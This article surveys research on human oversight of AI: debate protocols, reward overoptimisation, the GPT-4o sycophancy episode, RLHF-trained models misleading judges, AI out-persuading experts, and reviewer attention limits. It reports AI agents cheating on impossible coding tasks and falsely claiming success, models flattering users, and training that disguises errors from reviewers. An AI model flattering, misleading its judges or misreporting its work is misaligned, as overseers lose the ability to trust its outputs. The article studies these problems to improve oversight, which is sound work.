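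The researchers then gave different groups, of about 72 people each, different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. These were the results on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear effect |
| Quotations, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | Helped most | Made people worse |
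| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Two opposed arguments, as in a one-turn debate | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the search results with quotations raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. People could use the quotations even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and took the majority verdict on each uncertain sentence.

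The two opposing arguments kept people from relying too much on the AI, but also from benefiting when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. A longer debate, in which each side could answer the other, might have worked better.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and people who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people without help. A developer who tests an assistant on new judges may therefore be misled about how it will affect experienced ones.

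### Whether assisted people catch the AI's errors

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested a similar approach on a much wider range of questions, including science problems, long documents and conversations in which someone may be lying. More than 420 people answered without help. Their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Combining the human and AI answers according to confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions.

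The researchers also tested two kinds of help on the questions about which the AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The help therefore mainly led people to adopt correct answers.

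The other kind of help divided each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 18 on a set of very difficult academic questions, but made no difference to how well people detected deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, not whether anyone in it was being deceptive. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, where detecting deception is one of a judge's main tasks.

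The results can be better on a narrower task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing these judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than the mistakes they missed hurt them.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

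Many questions are too complicated for a judge to check even with good quotations. In recursive debate, the debaters break such a question into smaller ones and keep narrowing their dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems arguing about a large piece of software. The systems might narrow their dispute to which version of a code library is in use, which a judge can check quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

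This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe and presents 100 calculations, one for each joint. One calculation is wrong, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob can tell from experience with similar bridges that the conclusion is false. The rules require him to challenge a particular calculation, so he picks one at random and has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge checks a correct calculation and decides in Alice's favour.

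Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in the early debates between people as well as in theory. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument, because an honest engineer with 100 correct calculations would lose too. An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, but this gives up the efficiency of checking only a small part.

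### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

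If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob now wins. In the bridge example, he could give each calculation a 99% probability of being correct. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 calculations are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This lets Bob express serious doubt about the bridge without saying which joint is at fault. To defeat him, Alice would have to show that one of his probabilities is unreasonable, but she doesn't know where the error is either.

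But Bob could assign the same probabilities to an honest engineer's calculations, even if they were all correct. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its claims. The argument about the bridge is unstable, because lowering each probability from 99% to 98% reduces the chance that all the calculations are correct from 37% to 13%. An honest engineer could win if the bridge had enough spare strength to stand with any 90 of its 100 joints sound, because the chance that it was safe would then be above 99.99% in either case.

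Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any opponent. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. However, the protocol rejects true conclusions for which Alice can't find a stable argument. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

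The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, which the protocol can consult for answers to simple questions. It does not allow for some of those answers being wrong. Stability makes the conclusion less sensitive to imprecise probabilities at intermediate steps, but if people share a false belief about a simple question, the debate can reach a false conclusion from it. AISI describes the protocol as untested and has asked researchers to try it with human participants.

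### A protocol that allows for systematic error

Irving proposed a way to tolerate mistakes by the judges themselves in a 2025 post for UK AISI. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Unlike majority voting, the proposal doesn't require the errors to be independent, so everyone can make the same mistakes. It works as follows:

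1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones that people may answer wrongly. The rule can mark at most a share ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice uses people's mistakes to support a false statement, Bob can mark the questions they get wrong and correct the answers. He can also change correct answers to defeat a true statement, and he will win this way if Alice's argument depends on one answer. But if it depends on the majority of 201 answers, all in her favour, he can change only 100 and she still wins by 101 to 100. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would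 survive errors in any share ε of the answers.

Bob can't write a rule that covers every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. Researchers could test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate before it began, and Irving doesn't yet have a good solution to this.

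A more serious difficulty is deciding which questions the share ε refers to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%. The judges would then be wrong nearly every time, even though the assumption held for ordinary questions. Developers can record which questions trained debaters ask people, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

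One commenter on the post raised the opposite worry, that Bob might have too much power. If fewer than 1% of all questions are about fever medicine, Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice could never prove anything about the dose.

Irving reported no test of the proposal with people, and a trial would first need an estimate of ε. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly requires each user to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. A hospital could estimate both by planting known errors in records for staff to check, but many of the questions that matter most for AI have no known correct answers. The discussion of Irving's post suggests using larger teams of experts with more time to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. It also suggests raising ε until the debates stop producing useful results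 and then lowering it slightly, although this would set ε by the error the debates can tolerate rather than the error people make.

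## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy a fallible judge?

Skilled debaters could steer a debate towards the few questions that people get wrong, and training can have a similar effect without a debate. If parents tend to miss a wrong dose of fever medicine when the answer is friendly, a model trained on their votes will write friendlier answers, whether or not it gets the dose right more often.

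The same errors might do little harm in a survey. If 1,000 parents each rated a different answer, some ratings would be too high and others too low, and the average would be about right. But a developer training a model wants the answers with the highest scores, and the judge is more likely to have overrated those.

### Why judges overrate the best-scored answer

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a judge scores each of them:

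score = quality + error.

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors roughly cancel across all 16 answers, but the highest-scoring answer probably scored highest partly because of an error in its favor.

The standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 1²) = 1.414. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is on average about 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for an average of 1.25 of the best score.

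If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the best score rises to an average of 3.95. Quality now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so it contributes 0.79 points of that 3.95. The table gives the averages for different numbers of answers.

| Answers to choose from | Best score (error SD 1) | Its quality | Best score (error SD 2) | Its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
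| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 5.24 | 1.05 |

The less reliable judge gives higher scores to worse answers. A developer who saw only the scores would think this judge had found the better answers.

Quality still improves in both cases as the number of answers grows. But quality can fall if the judge's errors favour bad answers, for example when leaving out awkward facts makes an answer easier to read. If the correlation between quality and the larger error is −0.6, the best-scored of 16 answers has, on average, a score of 2.85 but a quality of −0.22, slightly worse than an answer picked at random.

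As with majority votes, using more judges helps only if their errors are independent. If five judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, averaging their scores reduces that deviation to 0.89, and the quality of the best-scored answer rises from 0.79 to 1.32. If all five make the same errors, the quality stays at 0.79. A reward model learns from many judges, so the errors that a model in training can still exploit are mainly those the judges share, such as overrating long or friendly answers.

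Even a slight bias can have a large effect. If RLHF finds the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose judges prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. By the logistic formula with β = 1, flattery is then worth a reward of 0.2. If half of the model's answers were flattering before training and τ is 0.05, the odds of flattery increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and 98% of the answers flatter afterwards. With a stronger penalty, at τ = 0.2, the figure is 73%.

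### Sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy means a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found a likely cause in existing preference data, where answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising answers for a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

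Later work has narrowed this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of human votes and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and preferring an answer that confirms a correct claim isn't the same as wanting flattery.

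This is good evidence that people don't vote for flattery everywhere, but it doesn't show that training on their votes is safe. Even a small preference for flattery, such as 55 to 45, can produce a model that nearly always flatters. The risk is probably concentrated in certain subjects and kinds of user, so an average over the whole dataset would hide it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

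OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

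Testing before the release didn't prevent the mistake. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

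The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same judgement as the new training signal. The expert testers came closest to providing an independent check. If the judge in the first example, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, scored the winning answer again and made the same error, the score would still be 2.50. A second judge with independent errors would give it only 1.25 on average, and the gap would alert the developer.

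OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. The case is strong evidence that a developer can miss such a problem while watching approval rise. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither statement includes measurements of how much each change contributed.

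### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

A wrong answer that seems right is harder to spot than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

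They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI answers, and the other used one that imitated human verdicts on this task. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

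| Training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied on their own test cases, which wrong programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being lazy.

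Later work has cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the texts so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the text at all, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. Training could therefore reward little except a convincing argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

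Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, with full texts, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the difference, but the model seems to matter too. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

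According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since people often judge answers without reading everything relevant. This defence has some merit, since a parent who votes without a dosing table is in much the same position as a reward model that can't see the text. The original experiments are best read as showing what may happen when the judge can't check the truth and the model can't easily find it. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think these experiments probably exaggerated its effects a good deal.

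### AI systems that out-persuade experts

How far a model could exploit this incentive depends partly on how persuasive it can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their views moved than after a non-political chat.

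| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | Extra points moved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

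The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to messages of human length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Accuracy mattered little, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on human judges. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false, with a correlation of 0.05.

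In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. A follow-up found no lasting effect on donations. The effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is less reassuring for training than for politics, because a judge's verdict enters the training data while the argument is still fresh.

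Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so their experiments don't show what RLHF trains models to do without that instruction. The participants were also giving opinions on policy and had not been hired to find mistakes. But the results do suggest that limiting how much an AI can write to its judge would be an easy precaution. Debate might also help by giving the opposing side an equally fast advocate.

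### Errors that reviewers miss in AI safety research

Persuasive mistakes are most dangerous in fields where nobody can safely wait to see whether a judgement was right. One such field is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Under a leading proposal, AI agents would do more and more of this research, and each generation would help assess whether the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. The group includes Irving, who helped to propose debate.

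The argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a more powerful system's behaviour in use. Training an agent on human approval of such work removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The second row of the table assumes that training removes each kind of mistake at the rate reviewers catch it. The third row assumes that training also turns 20 of the obvious mistakes into subtle ones, because the agent has learned to hide problems it can't solve.

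| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 out of 100 |
| Training removes mistakes | 5 | 45 | 41 out of 50 |
| Training also disguises some | 5 | 65 | 59 out of 70 |

In the second row, the research contains fewer mistakes than before training, and fewer escape review. But because reviewers now find 9 mistakes instead of 50, they may conclude that the work is more than five times as reliable, when the number they miss has fallen by less than a fifth. In the third row, the research looks much better than before training, but more mistakes escape review. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether training mainly removes mistakes or disguises them.

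Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect trouble. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Agents may also use arguments that people can't follow. And because agents share training data and methods, many of their papers could be wrong for the same reason.

This last problem can arise even if each paper is sound on its own. Suppose a reviewer starts out undecided, and ten papers each provide evidence that favours safety by two to one. If the papers are independent, the combined odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, which makes the probability of safety 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, and the probability would be about 67%.

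Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

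There is already evidence that AI agents misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. But they accept that people can easily catch many such errors at present, so these figures don't show that errors are becoming concentrated where reviewers are least able to spot them.

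### Whether better training can solve the problem

A defender of training on human judgement can reply that developers don't have to rely on approval alone, and that training amplifies corrections as well as judges' errors. In the earlier example, flattery earned a reward of 0.2 from judges' votes, and 98% of the trained model's answers were flattering. If a second signal subtracted 0.3 for flattery, the net reward would be −0.1, and the same training would reduce the share of flattering answers from 50% before training to 12% after it.

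OpenAI's experience gives some support for this, since the company says its main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. The experiments on wrong answers also support it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead of simulated human approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Accuracy also improved greatly when Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the text they needed. These results are good reason to believe that the problem lies in the reward and that a better reward can reduce it.

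The direct evidence on flattery is weaker, because OpenAI's account includes no figures and the two experiments measured correctness. Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who thought that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy slightly, but that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

All these remedies also require developers to know what they are correcting. They can penalise flattery because they have noticed it, and reward correct answers when someone knows the answers. For the research tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues, developers would need a training signal without the reviewers' blind spots. One option is to train agents on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but developers can't easily confirm this if they can't judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, a set of methods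 for judging work that people can't judge well unaided. Dividing a hard question into easier ones may help, but some of the easier ones will still require judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice.

Nobody has yet measured how serious the problem is. Bowkis and colleagues present no new data, and they don't estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss in AI-generated research or how that compares with human research. They do propose experiments that could help. Non-experts could review work that experts can check, or agents could try to reproduce completed research that is too recent to be in their training data. One team could also have an agent hide mistakes in a set of papers for a second team to find.

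Planted mistakes might be a poor substitute for those that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The doubts about their training set-up apply here too, but a review team with a good record of catching planted mistakes could still miss many accidental ones.

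## How much checking can human attention supply?

A review team that misses accidental mistakes might catch more of them with extra people, extra time or an AI assistant. But AI systems also keep producing more to check. The parent who compared two answers about fever medicine in under a minute could perhaps spend ten minutes on them, but not on each of the thousands of answers a model can write in a day.

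### Values as a message

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) treats human feedback as a message that loses information in two steps. First a person's values shape a judgement, then the person turns that judgement into a signal such as a vote. The parent, who cares about safety, plain language and reassurance, forms one overall impression of each answer, and the developer sees only which button the parent clicks.

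Each step can pass on a limited amount of information, measured in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The step with the smaller capacity limits the whole process, so if the parent's impression holds 4 bits about their values but a vote can carry only 1, the developer gets at most 1. If the parent wrote a paragraph instead, more of the impression would get through, but nothing the impression left out.

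A standard result called Fano's inequality turns lost information into a minimum error rate. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely value profiles, and each calls for different behaviour from an AI. Identifying one takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the signal carries 4 bits, 6 bits of uncertainty remain. The developer now guesses the profile and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knew the truth would need at most 1 bit to tell the developer whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most 10 more to name the correct profile. So 6 ≤ 1 + 10e, which means that

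e ≥ 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50%.

The real error rate is often higher. If the 4 bits identify which of 16 equal groups the profile belongs to, 64 candidates remain and the developer's guess is wrong 98% of the time. If a signal instead reveals the whole profile 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, it also carries 4 bits on average, but the error rate is 60%.

Cao's own lower bound applies the same reasoning to the harm an AI does by acting on the wrong values:

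expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2)/log M).

M is the number of profiles and C is the capacity of the whole process. Losses range from 0 to 1. The right behaviour for a profile has a loss of at most ε, and behaviour suited to any other profile has a loss of at least ε + Δ. With ε = 0 and Δ = 1, the formula gives the 50% figure from the example. Reducing the expected loss to 10% would require a capacity of at least 8 bits, and each doubling of the number of profiles would add 0.9 bits to that minimum.

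### Whether more labels help

The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels cannot push the loss below the bound. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that every label concerns a newly drawn set of values, so the AI has only one signal about the values it must act on. If one person with settled values answered three different questions at 4 bits each, the answers could carry up to 12 bits in total, and Fano's inequality would then set no minimum error.

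Real votes carry much less than 4 bits. The judge in an earlier example who skimmed for a minute was right 70% of the time, and such a vote carries only

1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.12 bits.

Even with perfectly chosen questions and independent errors, conveying 10 bits would take more than 80 of these votes, which is a lot of work but possible. More votes don't help when every vote loses the same information. A parent who can't check the dose gives the developer no information about it, however many votes they cast.

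Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound on the loss. It adds a penalty to the average loss on the training data:

√((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Here m is the number of labels, KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Cao shows that capacity limits the average KL to mC plus further terms. Substituting mC for KL leaves a penalty of at least √(C/2), which doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. At 4 bits (2.77 nats, the unit the formula uses), that minimum is 1.18. No loss can exceed 1, so the capacity version of the upper bound is uninformative in this example, although a particular model might have a much smaller KL.

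The two bounds also apply to the same quantity only if the training data come from the artificial mix of profiles used for the lower bound and the loss the developer measures matches the true loss on average. Cao's argument is mathematical and leaves measuring people's capacity to future work. It gives developers good reason to ask which step loses the information, but they can't yet use it to calculate how many judges to hire.

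AI could help a judge make better use of limited capacity by choosing informative questions or laying out the evidence clearly. Often, though, the AI does the judging and the person only watches for its mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators watched their screens for the faint blips that marked German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, subjects spent two hours watching a simulated radar display for an occasional double step of its pointer.

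In one experiment on sustained attention, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Academies. The same pattern appeared in many later experiments. The decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop attending to the display for a while. The cause matters to a company that employs reviewers, because a person who has become reluctant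 to raise alarms may need different incentives, while a person who has stopped looking needs a break.

Reading an AI's answer is very different from watching a pointer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with complicated displays in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals. In another experiment, watching three displays at once made performance decline sooner. The half-hour figure is therefore a reason to measure how reviewers' accuracy changes during a shift, but not a rule for how long a shift should last.

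### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this with security screening and mammography in mind. Their subjects looked for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

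If people who review AI work behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. Reviewers would miss 3.5 errors in every 100 answers from a model that is wrong half of the time, and 0.3 in every 100 from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The better model is still much safer, but its errors are 50 times rarer while its undetected errors are only about 12 times rarer.

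The most dangerous errors may be rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

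Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offer a more hopeful explanation. They argue that people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they could correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. An "undo" button would help a reviewer who answered too quickly but not one whose attention had drifted.

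Wolfe and other colleagues later tested seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists them, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only remedy that improved the detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also made people raise more false alarms.

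A developer could copy this remedy by occasionally giving reviewers a batch full of planted errors and showing them which ones they missed. The false alarms would take more time, and planted errors may not resemble accidental ones. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people examine every image, which takes twice as much attention.

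### Relying on the machine's verdict

People who review an AI's work usually know what the AI concluded, and this influences where they look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on this and distinguishes two problems. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means letting an imperfect aid replace one's own judgement. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

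A parent who uses an app to check doses makes an error of omission if the app fails to flag a dangerous dose and the parent doesn't look at the packet. If the app recommends the wrong dose and the parent gives it, that is an error of commission.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. Their review predates today's language models, but some of the trials of AI assistance described earlier found the same over-reliance.

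### Code review when output doubles

Software companies now face the shortage of attention. Before a programmer's change goes into a product, a colleague normally reviews it as a "pull request". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

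Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so He and colleagues are cautious about how much of the increase they attribute to AI. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold.

He and colleagues report what share of pull requests received each kind of review. The table shows those shares as approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

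| Kind of human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Review without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew about as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention and spread it over more work. Or people may have had less to add because AI reviewers had already commented. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

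The available measures showed no damage. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals also depend on someone noticing a problem, which is the ability in question.

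People took AI-written changes seriously when they reviewed them. These changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company kept up mainly by sending less work through human review. Its official measure of success was the number of merged pull requests, which included the extra output but didn't show the reduction in checking. This was one company with generous AI budgets, so others may not get the same gains, but any company whose output grows faster than its staff will have to make the same choice.

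### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers often respond to unreliable AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely on the system too much.

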